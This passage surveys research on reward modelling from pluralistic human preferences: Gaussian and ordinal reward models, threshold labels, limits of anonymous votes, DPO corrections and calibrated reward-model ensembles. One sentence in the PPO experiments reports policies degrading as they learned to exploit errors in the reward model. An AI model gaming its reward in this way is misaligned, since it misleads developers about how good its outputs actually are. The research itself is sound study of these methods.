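In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues show that comparisons alone cannot determine the means and standard deviations of a Gaussian reward model. Adding the same amount to every mean leaves the predicted vote shares unchanged. So does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, because that number cancels out of the formula. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 0.5 predict a 92% vote share for the first response, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 5. Bradley-Terry scores can also be shifted without changing the predictions, but they can't be rescaled, because the model fixes the amount of noise in advance.

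Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the shift and the scale could differ from prompt to prompt. This doesn't change which of two responses to a prompt has the higher mean or the higher 1st percentile, but it does affect policy training, because the optimal policy depends on scores divided by the KL coefficient. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the coefficient. If some prompts have larger scales than others, the policy will move further from the reference policy on those prompts for no good reason. Shifts that differ between prompts could also change an $r^2$ calculated across many prompts, since they alter the variance of the means.

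Fang and colleagues solve the problem by adding labels for individual responses. They set two quality thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, and label each response by whether its value reaches each one, which sorts responses into bad, normal and good. Under a bell curve, the probability of reaching threshold $k$ is

$$q_k = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - \tau_k}{s}\right)$$

Two thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns. Writing $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, the solution is

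$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

We can check this on the bakery responses with thresholds at 0 and 2. Response A reaches the lower threshold 69% of the time and the upper one 31%, so $z_1 = 0.5$ and $z_2 = -0.5$, which gives $s = 2$ and $\mu = 1$. Response B reaches the lower threshold 98% of the time and the upper one 2%, which gives $s = 0.5$ and the same mean. One threshold would not be enough, because many combinations of mean and spread give the same probability of reaching it.

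During training, Fang and colleagues added the loss on these labels, with a weight of 0.1, to the usual loss on soft labels. Existing preference datasets rarely include ratings of individual responses, so they generated the threshold labels using a public reward model, Skywork, and two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The language models rated each response on six qualities, including accuracy and clarity. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of each model's scores.

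These labels do not match the theory well. The proof requires the probability that a response reaches each threshold as hidden context varies, for example across annotators. A single AI judge gives each response one label, which cannot show that 69% of people find the response acceptable and 31% find it excellent. If the network could predict the judge's labels perfectly, the threshold loss would favour very narrow distributions, even for responses that people disagree about.

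### Whether the thresholds explain the gains

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and how well each source of threshold labels does on the same benchmark.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Accuracy of the label source |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | – |
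| Gaussian | 73.2% | – |
| Gaussian, thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 86.1% |
| Gaussian, thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Gaussian, thresholds from Skywork | 82.1% | 93.1% |

Without thresholds, modelling the spread of scores made no consistent difference. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the Gaussian version scored 3.4 percentage points higher than soft-label Bradley-Terry on MultiPref but 0.7 to 3.5 points lower on three other datasets. With 8 billion parameters, it scored 5.7 points higher on MultiPref and 1.1 points higher on HelpSteer2. Fang and colleagues report that Evan Frick's 2025 thesis, *Reward Modeling for Human Preferences*, also found that Gaussian models performed about as well as Bradley-Terry.

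Threshold labels usually improved accuracy, but by varying amounts. When the 3-billion-parameter model was trained on HelpSteer3 instead, its accuracy was 80% to 84% with thresholds and 78% to 79% without. The improvement was smaller on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, where accuracy was 61% to 63% with thresholds and 60% to 61% without. The MultiPref model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash thresholds scored 58.2% on PPE-P, slightly below the 59.3% for soft-label Bradley-Terry.

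Fang and colleagues also found that calibration improved, as measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. On RewardBench, the score fell from 0.209 for soft-label Bradley-Terry to 0.167 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash thresholds. But RewardBench has one correct answer per pair, so a better score means that the model was more confident when it was right, not that its predictions were closer to annotators' vote shares.

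Determining the shift and scale cannot directly explain these gains. Accuracy depends on which response has the higher mean and the Brier score on the predicted probabilities, and shifting or rescaling the distributions changes neither. The threshold labels must have helped in another way, either by adding information about which responses are good or by making it easier to learn from limited data.

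The simpler explanation for the MultiPref results in the table is that the labels added information, because all three label sources were more accurate than the models trained without thresholds. The labels made little difference when a model was already strong. An 8-billion-parameter Gaussian model trained on HelpSteer2 reached 88.2% accuracy without thresholds, above both DeepSeek judges, and 87.6% to 88.8% with thresholds. But the trained models did not just copy their label sources. Labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash led to better results than labels from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though Flash was the less accurate judge, and the HelpSteer3 model trained with Flash's labels reached 83.8%, above Flash's own 81.7%.

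Fang and colleagues also ran a simulation without any outside model. They drew the threshold labels from the same true score distributions that generated the votes, so the labels matched the theory. The model with thresholds recovered both the means and the spreads better than a plain Gaussian model, and still did better when 40% of the threshold labels were wrong. This supports the claim that thresholds can make the spread meaningful. It does not settle whether that is why accuracy improved on real data, because the simulated labels also added information about each response. A Bradley-Terry model trained with the same extra labels would help to separate the two explanations, but the comparison does not include one.

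The thresholds also helped when the reward models were used to choose responses or train language models. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Fang and colleagues generated 64 responses to each of 500 prompts and used a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, to judge the picks. Reward models with thresholds picked better responses than those without, and ranking by a lower quantile worked better than ranking by the mean.

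They then trained policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The policies trained with threshold models kept their quality, while those trained with the plain Gaussian and majority-label models soon got worse as they learned to exploit errors in the reward model. Scale affects policy training, so identification could have contributed to this difference. But UltraRM-13b gives each response a single score, so neither experiment tested whether the responses suited people who disagree.

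### Learning from ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a categorical model with similar quality labels. The method prompts a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9 and uses its probabilities for the nine digits as the score distribution, so it needs no new output layer. The loss resembles the categorical loss above, but ties count as failures. If both responses were certain to score 5, the predicted chance of the preferred one winning would be zero. Training therefore pushes preferred responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1. Optional quality labels guide bad responses to ratings of 1–3, normal ones to 4–6 and good ones to 7–9.

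The same 32-billion-parameter model was 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points more accurate when trained with the new loss than with the Bradley-Terry loss. In a separate test on role-play conversations with a smaller model, Bradley-Terry scored 63.5% overall, Bradley-Terry with an added margin term 64.2%, and the ordinal model 64.3%. As with the Gaussian models, the distribution alone added little, but quality labels raised the ordinal model's score to 65.4%.

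Quality labels also cut the calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%. The researchers measured this error against whether responses were bad, normal or good, not against vote shares. They argue that a distribution with several peaks can capture disagreement between annotators, but they did not test this because their main training data had only one winner per pair.

Developers can avoid the scale problem by collecting ratings instead of comparisons. In *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modelling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have each annotator put a response into one of six categories with fixed rewards.

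| Category | Reward |
|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 1 |
| Neutral, harmless | 0.5 |
| Not helpful, harmless | −1 |
| Helpful, harmful | −1 |
| Neutral, harmful | −1.5 |
| Not helpful, harmful | −3 |

Their reward model learns to predict the share of annotators who choose each category. They train it with an optimal-transport loss, which measures the minimum movement of probability between categories needed to turn the predicted distribution into the observed one. Each move is measured as the amount of probability moved times the difference in reward between the two categories.

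Suppose 90% of people find a response helpful and harmless, and 10% find it neutral and harmless. One prediction puts that 10% in "not helpful, harmless", and another puts it in "not helpful, harmful". Cross-entropy penalizes both errors equally because it depends only on the probability given to the categories people chose. The optimal-transport loss is 0.15 for the milder error and 0.35 for the more serious one.

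But "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both have a reward of −1, so moving probability between them does not change the loss. The loss therefore cannot distinguish a useless but safe answer from a useful but dangerous one, which is the distinction that divided the HH-RLHF labels.

Li and colleagues lacked ratings from a real crowd, so they used a commercial language model to play a variety of people and rate 24,000 responses. They report that policies trained with their reward model suited this simulated population better. Part of their evaluation used the reward model's own predictions, which favours policies trained to score well on it.

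Policy training replaces the predicted distribution with its average reward. A response that half of people find helpful and harmless, and half find unhelpful and harmful, has an average of −1. So does one that everybody finds harmless but unhelpful, so the policy receives the same reward for both.

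## What comparisons cannot reveal about a population

Two populations vote on the bakery question, and 60% of each choose response A. Everyone votes according to the Bradley-Terry model, and a person's margin is how much more they value A than B. In the uniform population, everyone has a margin of +0.41 and picks A 60% of the time. In the split population, 80% of people have a margin of about +1.09 and pick A 75% of the time, while the other 20% have a margin of about −5.52 and almost never pick it. Three quarters of 80% is 60%, so the overall vote is the same.

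The average margin is +0.41 in the uniform population and −0.23 in the split one, so B is better on average in the split population. We cannot distinguish the two populations from anonymous vote counts on this pair, however many people vote. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a reference policy that generates both responses equally often, a policy trained on the votes would generate A 58 times as often as B in both populations. A policy trained on average utility would generate B ten times as often as A in the split population.

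The relevant distribution is the spread of reward functions across a population. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), comparisons encode the probability of preferring one response to another, which is one number per pair. That number does not show how strongly the minority feels, because a person's chance of picking A cannot fall below zero. If the minority's margin were −50 instead of −5.52, A's share of the vote would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the average margin would fall to about −9.

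### Why more votes do not help

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average utility from votes alone. Their example has two responses, A and B, and two equal groups of people. Everyone values A at 0. In one scenario, half of the people value B at 3 and the other half at −1, so B averages 1. In another, half value B at 1 and the other half at −3, so B averages −1. Everyone votes for the response they value more, so B gets exactly half of the votes in both scenarios. A method that uses only the votes must therefore rank A and B the same way both times, which is wrong in one of the scenarios.

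This example depends on people never making mistakes. If they voted according to the Bradley-Terry model, B would get 61% of the votes in the first scenario and 39% in the second, so the better response would win each time. But random error does not remove the problem in general. Shirali and colleagues credit Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang with extending the result to Bradley-Terry voters, and themselves extend it to any model in which the chance of a vote changes smoothly with the margin.

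One of their proofs keeps the average margin fixed while concentrating it in fewer people. Suppose everyone has a margin of +0.5, so that A gets 62% of the vote. If instead 1% of people have a margin of 50 and the rest are indifferent, the average is still 0.5, but A's share drops to 50.5%, and it takes about 40,000 votes to distinguish that from an even split with reasonable confidence. If 0.1% of people have a margin of 500, it takes about 4 million. The same method works for any ranking of the responses, so no fixed number of votes guarantees a result better than guessing. Enough votes would still eventually reveal the right answer in each of these populations, which is not true of the split population.

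Both arguments rely on some people having very strong preferences. If nobody's margin were larger than 4 in either direction, a 60% vote for A would guarantee that A had the higher average. Someone with a margin of 4 picks their favourite 98% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the minority in the split population. A developer who could justify a limit on how strongly people feel could therefore infer which option has the higher average from a clear enough vote, but would need evidence other than the votes to justify that limit.

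### Asking the same person twice

Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes the two populations, just as it distinguished random answers from fixed preferences in the earlier test. Two different people agree 52% of the time in both populations, but people repeat their own answer 52% of the time in the uniform population and 70% of the time in the split one.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that the gap between these two rates measures lasting disagreement. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, the gap equals half the variance of each person's average vote across the population. The gap is 18 percentage points in the split population and zero in the uniform one.

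Saravanan and colleagues also consider people who have no preference but have to choose anyway. If 20% of people always pick A and the other 80% toss a coin, A again gets 60%. Letting people abstain measures how many are indifferent, but repeated votes do not, because someone with no preference and someone with a weak one can give similar answers. The researchers show that developers need both repeated votes and abstentions to determine which way the population leans, how much lasting disagreement there is and how many people have no preference. They tested this only on simulated votes, and their proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent given that person's preferences. People who remember and repeat their first answer would make the disagreement look more lasting than it is.

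Repeated votes still do not reveal average utility. Suppose we weaken the minority's margin in the split population from −5.52 to −4 and adjust the majority's slightly to keep the vote at 60%. The average margin rises from −0.23 to +0.06, which makes A the better response, but the rate at which people repeat their answers falls by less than one percentage point.

### A first-order correction to DPO

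Shirali and colleagues use linked votes for a more modest purpose, which is to improve DPO without making it exact. Writing $m$ for a person's margin and $\bar m$ for the average, they approximate the vote share by

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(m)] \approx \sigma(\bar m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar m)\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$$

Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term, as if the population were one person with the average margin. The second term corrects for the curvature of the logistic function. When $\bar m$ is positive, the function flattens as margins grow, so $\sigma''$ is negative and disagreement moves the vote towards 50%. If people differ, a 60% vote therefore suggests a larger average margin than it would if they were all alike.

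For example, suppose half the people have a margin of 2 and the other half a margin of 0. The average margin is 1, and A gets 69% of the vote. Ordinary DPO would infer a margin of 0.80 from that vote, and the corrected version would infer 1.01.

The correction requires the variance of people's margins. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that works by minimising an average loss over anonymous votes can estimate it reliably, even with unlimited data. With linked votes, they estimate it as

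$$\mathrm{Var}(m) \approx \frac{P(\text{same person picks A twice}) - P(\text{A})^2}{\sigma'(\bar m)^2}$$

The numerator is the variance of people's chances of picking A. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic function converts it into a variance of margins. During training, the policy's implied score gap is used in place of $\bar m$, and a separate model predicts how likely one person is to make two given choices. That model can learn from each person's votes on two different questions, so nobody has to answer the same question twice, but it has to generalise to the case where both questions are the same.

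The correction fails in the split population. The true variance there is 7.0, but the formula estimates it at 1.5 even if we give it the correct average, because the minority's strong feelings barely affect how they vote. If we fit the corrected formula to this pair alone, starting from a gap of zero, it settles at a margin of about +0.69, which is further from the true −0.23 than the uncorrected +0.41. A variance does not show which side has the stronger feelings, so the correction assumes that the vote understates the majority's lead. This assumption works when disagreement is mild and roughly symmetrical, as in the example with margins of 2 and 0.

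Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small simulation, not on a language model. The simulation had 40 prompts, 40 responses and three equally common types of user, each with a different favourite response. Ordinary DPO favoured the compromise response in the middle, while the policy that was best on average favoured responses on either side of it. Corrected DPO came closer to the best policy, and closer still when they made the correction stronger than the theory recommends.

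### A vote from every type of user

Much richer data makes an exact method possible. Suppose people fall into a known number of equally common types, and one person of each type votes on every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that training only on the pairs on which all the voters agree recovers the policy that is best for average utility.

To see why, suppose there are $n$ types with margins $m_1, \dots, m_n$. The chance that all of them pick A is the product of the $\sigma(m_i)$, and the chance that all pick B is the product of the $\sigma(-m_i)$. Under Bradley-Terry, $\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m) = e^{m}$, so the ratio of the two chances is $e^{m_1 + \dots + m_n}$. Therefore

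$$P(\text{all pick A} \mid \text{all agree}) = \sigma(n \bar m)$$

The loss is the DPO loss on unanimous pairs, with the implied score gap multiplied by $n$. It is consistent, meaning that with enough data it leads to the correct policy.

We can treat the split population as five types, four with a margin of 1.09 and one with −5.52. All five agree on only about one pair in 190, but when they do, they choose B 76% of the time, because the four majority types occasionally all pick B while the fifth almost never picks A. A 76% share corresponds to a margin of −1.16, and dividing by five gives the true average of −0.23. The method gets the right answer by discarding more than 99% of the votes on pairs like this one.

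Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, no consistent loss can use the other pairs too. Suppose that one type is practically certain to pick A, another is practically certain to pick B, and two more are undecided. The four possible voting patterns are then all split. For the loss to be consistent, the effects of these patterns on the policy must cancel out at the correct average margin, whatever the two undecided types prefer. This happens only if none of the four patterns has any effect.

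The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry voters and a loss that depends on the two responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. Developers can avoid the restriction by fitting a separate reward model to each type, averaging the scores, relabelling the comparisons with the averages and then running DPO. This uses all the votes but requires training and storing a model for every type.

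Shirali and colleagues tested the consistent loss on the three simulated types of user described earlier, who preferred different lengths of text. The table shows how often the trained models agreed with the average reward on test pairs, averaged over five runs.

| Method | One vote per pair, from a random type | Unanimous votes, consistent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

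Both methods improved in every run, by 2 to 7 percentage points for the reward model and 1 to 9 points for DPO. But the comparison did not account for the extra data the consistent loss needs. When the types disagreed on a pair, the researchers drew new votes until all three agreed instead of discarding the pair, which would not be possible with real annotators. Redrawing kept the number of training pairs the same for both versions, but the consistent loss used at least three times as many votes, and probably many more.

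Part of the improvement may also have come from cleaner labels. Three matching votes are less likely than a single vote to result from random error, and cleaner labels would help even if everyone had the same preferences. A comparison with ordinary training on three votes per pair would show how much of the gain came from handling disagreement.

Even a complete voting record for every type does not reveal the level of each person's scores, because adding 10 to every score a person gives changes none of their votes. For this reason, Shirali and colleagues argue for average utility as the goal. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's scores gives a ranking that such shifts cannot change. Ranking responses by the lowest score anyone gives them, for instance, would depend on levels that votes do not reveal.

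Comparisons also don't reveal how one person's units of utility compare with another's. Gaussian reward models have a similar ambiguity of scale. The calculations above avoid this problem by assuming that everyone makes random errors in the same way, which implies that people who vote more consistently have stronger preferences. But someone may vote consistently because they read carefully, and averaging Bradley-Terry margins would then give that person extra influence.

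### Choosing among three responses

Developers may want to know what kinds of people make up a population and how common each kind is. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study whether votes can reveal this. They assume that a response has a list of known features $\psi(x,y)$, such as directness and length, and that a person's score is a weighted sum of them:

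$$r(x,y) = w \cdot \psi(x,y)$$

The weights $w$ differ from person to person, and the aim is to recover their distribution across the population. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that this is impossible if each person votes on only one pair, even with infinitely many people. In their counterexample, half the population has weights $w$ and the other half has the opposite weights, $-w$. Votes on every pair then split 50–50, whatever the value of $w$. This includes zero, which would mean that nobody cares about any of the features.

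A choice among three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose the only feature is directness. The recommendation scores 1, the list of questions scores −1, and a third response that mixes the two scores 0. In the divided population, half of the people have a weight of 3 on directness and the other half −3. In the indifferent population, everyone has a weight of 0.

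| | Divided population | Indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on any pair | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Share choosing the mixed response out of three | 5% | 33% |

Someone who picks a favourite out of three options has in effect made two comparisons, so we know that the same person prefers the favourite to both of the others. Votes by different people on separate pairs don't give us this information.

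Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) had already proved, for economists' models of consumer choice, that such data determine the whole distribution of weights. Chidambaram and colleagues apply the theorem to preference training. It assumes that choices follow the three-way version of the Bradley-Terry model, with scores that are weighted sums of features, and it has four further conditions:

- People choose from at least three responses.
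- Very large weights are rare enough for the distribution's moments (the averages of its powers) to determine it. Bell curves and most other common distributions qualify.
- The features vary freely in every direction around zero. A small range is enough.
- People's weights are independent of the prompts and responses they see.

Under these conditions, one choice per person is enough if there are infinitely many people. The last condition fails if people write their own prompts, as they did in the PRISM dataset, because what people ask about may depend on what they value. The theorem also concerns what unlimited data could reveal, but a realistic reward model has so many features that estimating the distribution of weights could take an impractical amount of data.

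Chidambaram and colleagues say binary comparisons are insufficient when each person supplies a finite amount of data, but their proof covers only one vote per person. Their counterexample fails with two votes per person, because someone who compared the recommendation with the mixed response twice would give the same answer 91% of the time in the divided population and 50% of the time in the indifferent one. They note that many varied comparisons from one person would reveal that person's weights, although the number required grows with the number of features. Linking several votes to each person is therefore another solution, and the algorithms that fit user types depend on it.

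Some developers already collect data that links one person's choices. InstructGPT's contractors ranked several responses at a time, and keeping each ranking whole instead of splitting it into pairs would have preserved those links without extra labelling.

The assumption about features also weakens the earlier conclusion about average utility, because the impossibility proofs allow a response to have any value, unrelated to the values of other responses. If scores are weighted sums of features, developers can make A and B differ only a tenth as much, which shrinks everyone's margin to a tenth. A then gets 51.0% of the vote in the uniform population but 49.5% in the split one. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so strong feelings count nearly in proportion to their strength. In principle, votes on very similar responses would reveal the average even if they were anonymous, but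 measuring such close votes takes very large samples, and people may not notice small differences.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated users, each with one of three personalities. Two of the personalities were exact opposites, each shared by 30% of users, and the remaining 40% had the third. Each user chose once among three phrases describing behaviour, such as "act wild and crazy". An algorithm then fitted a separate policy to each type of user it inferred. The table shows how accurately the best-matching policy predicted the choices of users with each personality.

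| Method | Type 1 | Opposite of type 1 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types inferred from choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Types inferred from choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| One policy for everyone (ordinary DPO) | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| True types known, with more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved accuracy for the two opposite types, as the theory predicts, but accuracy remained far below what was possible when the types were known. Part of the improvement comes from the extra information in a choice among three options rather than from identifiability. A simpler method, which grouped users by the text they chose, also improved with three-way choices, by about 1 to 2 percentage points for each type.

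## Fitting several reward functions to anonymous votes

Developers cannot recover the true mix of people from anonymous votes, but they can look for a mix that would produce the same votes. They can model the population as a distribution over reward functions, each with a weight. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and colleagues call such a set of reward functions an ensemble. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward functions that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer that response.

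If the ensemble has $k$ reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that add up to 1, its predicted vote share is

$$\hat p(A \succ B) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(A) > r_j(B)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A function's whole weight goes to the response it scores higher, however small the gap. An ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between predicted and true shares averages at most $\varepsilon$ over pairs sampled from a base model. It can therefore be badly wrong on a few pairs.

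### Three responses, two ensembles

Suppose response C to the bakery question combines a recommendation with a few questions. In the population, 70% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer C to A, and 70% prefer C to B. The table gives two ensembles of three reward functions, described by how each function ranks the responses.

| Ranking | Weight in ensemble 1 | Weight in ensemble 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 0.4 | 0.1 |
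| B, C, A | 0.3 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.3 |

Both ensembles are perfectly calibrated. For example, the functions that prefer A to B have a total weight of 0.7 in each, made up of 0.4 and 0.3 in ensemble 1 and 0.1 and 0.6 in ensemble 2. But ensemble 1 predicts that, if people could choose among all three responses, 40% would pick A and 30% would pick C, while ensemble 2 predicts 10% and 60%. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Developers who want to know people's favourites among three or more responses have to ask for rankings or for a choice from the whole set.

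### How many functions it takes

If each person's choices follow a fixed ranking, an ensemble containing each person's own reward function would match every vote share. Developers don't know those functions, and there could be thousands of them. But for one prompt with $m$ responses, there is always a perfectly calibrated ensemble of at most $m(m-1)/2 + 1$ functions, or 46 for ten responses.

Halpern and colleagues prove that fitting several reward functions to anonymous votes is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP. This is true even for a single prompt with exactly known vote shares. The problem is hard because it requires telling whether any population could have produced a given set of shares. For example, no population could have A beat B, B beat C and C beat A with 90% of the vote each. One person's ranking can agree with at most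 two of those three results, so the shares can add up to at most 200%. With many responses, there are too many constraints of this kind to check.

Approximate calibration takes far fewer functions. For a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$, $1/(4\varepsilon)$ functions (rounded up) are enough, however many people, prompts and responses there are. To prove this, Halpern and colleagues pick $k$ people at random and give their reward functions equal weight. The expected squared error on a pair is then $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, as in an opinion poll of $k$ people, which is at most $1/(4k)$. At least one panel of $k$ people must do as well as the average panel. For an error of 0.01, or a typical miss of ten percentage points, 25 functions are enough. Eight functions guarantee an error of about 0.03, or 18 points. The proof shows that a good small ensemble exists, but developers can't use it to find one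 without knowing people's reward functions.

A calibrated ensemble could include a function with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues measure this by a disagreement score, the chance that a function and a random person prefer different responses in a random pair. They call a function an outlier if its score exceeds $\beta'$ times the lowest achievable score, plus an allowance of $(\beta'+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where the developer chooses $\beta' \geq 2$. Outliers can have a total weight of at most $1/(\beta'-1)$, and removing them leaves an error of at most

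$$\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\beta'-1}\right)^2$$

Developers can do this without knowing the true vote shares, by removing the functions that differ most from the ensemble's own predictions.

The guarantee is useful mainly where people mostly agree. Suppose an ensemble is perfectly calibrated, the best single function disagrees with people 10% of the time, and $\beta' = 5$. Outliers are then functions that disagree with people more than half the time. Together they have at most a quarter of the ensemble's weight, and removing them raises the calibration error by at most 0.0625, which corresponds to a typical miss of 25 percentage points. But if every pair splits 70 to 30, the lowest achievable disagreement score is 0.3, so the outlier threshold is 1.5. Scores can't exceed 1, so no function counts as an outlier.

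### Adding one reward model at a time

Searching for all the functions and weights at once is impractical, so Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble in stages:

1. Fit a reward model to the soft labels by minimising $(p - \sigma(d))^2$, where $d$ is the score gap between the two responses.
2. For each pair, calculate the residual $e = p - \hat p$, the part of the vote share that the ensemble has not yet matched.
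3. Fit a new reward model, from the same starting checkpoint, by minimising $(e - \sigma(d))^2$.
4. Add it to the ensemble and recalculate all the weights to minimise the error on the training data.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the ensemble reaches a set size or stops improving on held-out data.

On the bakery pair, the first model scores A higher, so the ensemble predicts a share of 1 and the residual is −0.3. Since $\sigma(d)$ can't be negative, the second model gets closest to the residual by scoring B much higher than A. Weighting the two models 0.7 and 0.3 then reproduces the vote.

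The result of step 3 depends on which response comes first. If the data list B first, the soft label is 0.3, the first prediction is 0 and the residual is +0.3. The second model then fits the residual best by giving B a 30% chance, so it favours A again. Averaged over both orders, the target for A is $0.5 + e$, or 0.2, which favours B. The procedure therefore makes sense only if the order is random across similar pairs.

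### Ensembles of Llama models

Halpern and colleagues trained an ensemble of eight Llama-3-8B reward models on each of the four datasets with several votes per pair: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR. They measured the mean squared error on held-out prompts. Most of the improvement came from the first few models, and the gains tapered off at around six. On every dataset, two to four models were enough to beat their benchmark, the best possible single model that gives yes-or-no answers.

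Such a model always picks the majority's favourite, so its squared error on a pair with majority share $p$ is $(1-p)^2$. This benchmark is generous in one respect, because it assumes the model knows the majority's choice on every held-out pair. In another respect it is very weak. Predicting an even split for every pair gives an error of $(p-0.5)^2$, and

$$(1-p)^2 - (p-0.5)^2 = 0.75 - p$$

Always predicting 50% beats the benchmark whenever the average majority share is below 75%. Taken at face value, the averages for MultiPref (63%) and HelpSteer2 (74%) are below that. Two reward functions with opposite rankings and equal weights predict 50% for every pair, so an ensemble could beat the benchmark on these datasets without learning anything about people's preferences. The results on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR are better evidence because the averages there are 76% and 84%.

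The benchmark also leaves out the probability that a single Bradley-Terry model can output. For the three bakery responses, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict shares of 67%, 57% and 73%, and the true shares are 70%, 60% and 70%. The mean squared error is 0.0009, compared with 0.11 for the best yes-or-no model. A fairer test would compare the ensemble with the probabilities from one reward model trained on the same soft labels.

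Halpern and colleagues treat a single reward model as giving yes-or-no answers because a policy trained on it with a small KL coefficient almost always produces the higher-scoring response. That is a good reason to compare policies this way, but calibration error measures the reward models rather than the policies trained on them.

A single model's probabilities may still be poor in practice. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that the predictions of reward models trained on binary judgments correlate only weakly with users' overall preferences where users disagree. Adding synthetic judgments to estimate how much users might disagree improved the predictions.

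Halpern and colleagues also checked whether the reward models in each ensemble differ. They generated 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts, ranked them with every reward model, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, scaled so that 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The rankings differed on all four datasets and were most alike on Reddit TL;DR. But low agreement between rankings doesn't show that the models represent different viewpoints, because the rankings of two badly trained models would also differ.

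The models' top-ranked responses illustrate some of the differences between them. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, all five models shown ranked cautious, neutral answers highest, but these answers varied in length and in how much they stressed faith or evidence. For a question about the most difficult sport, the first and fifth models appear to have ranked the same answer highest. The researchers picked these prompts as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the models differ.

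### What several functions can do that one cannot

An ensemble can match votes that no single reward function can, such as the earlier cycle in which each of three responses beats the next by two votes to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that three annotators with different rankings are enough to produce a cycle, so three equally weighted reward functions, one per annotator, reproduce it exactly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes another way to allow for cycles, using a model that gives each response several numbers instead of one score.

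This advantage can only appear when annotators compare at least three responses to the same prompt. PersonalLLM has about 25 pairs per prompt, but the other three datasets have about two, so they offer few chances to observe a cycle.

More practically, each function in an ensemble ranks all the responses consistently, so developers can train a separate policy on each function. With the first ensemble above, one policy would favour the recommendation, another the questions and a third the mixture. A single Bradley-Terry model might predict the votes almost as well, but training on it would produce only one policy, which would favour C.

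### Other ways to divide anonymous votes

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, fit several Bradley-Terry models at once and let their weights depend on the prompt:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,A) - r_k(x,B)\big)$$

One reward function could get the most weight for medical questions and another for poems. Each function gives a probability that a response is preferred instead of a yes-or-no preference, so single binary votes are enough for training. A penalty on uneven weights keeps any one function from getting nearly all the weight.

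Whether the fitted functions correspond to real groups is doubtful. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, adapt a 2016 result about groups that follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings. If there are $k$ groups, rankings of $2k-1$ or fewer responses do not always determine the groups, however many rankings there are. Even two groups can require rankings of four responses. (The earlier result that choices among three are enough relied on scores being weighted sums of known features.)

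For example, suppose half of a population ranks four responses A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. In a second population, the two halves rank them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Any three of the responses get the same rankings in both populations. Only a ranking of all four shows whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

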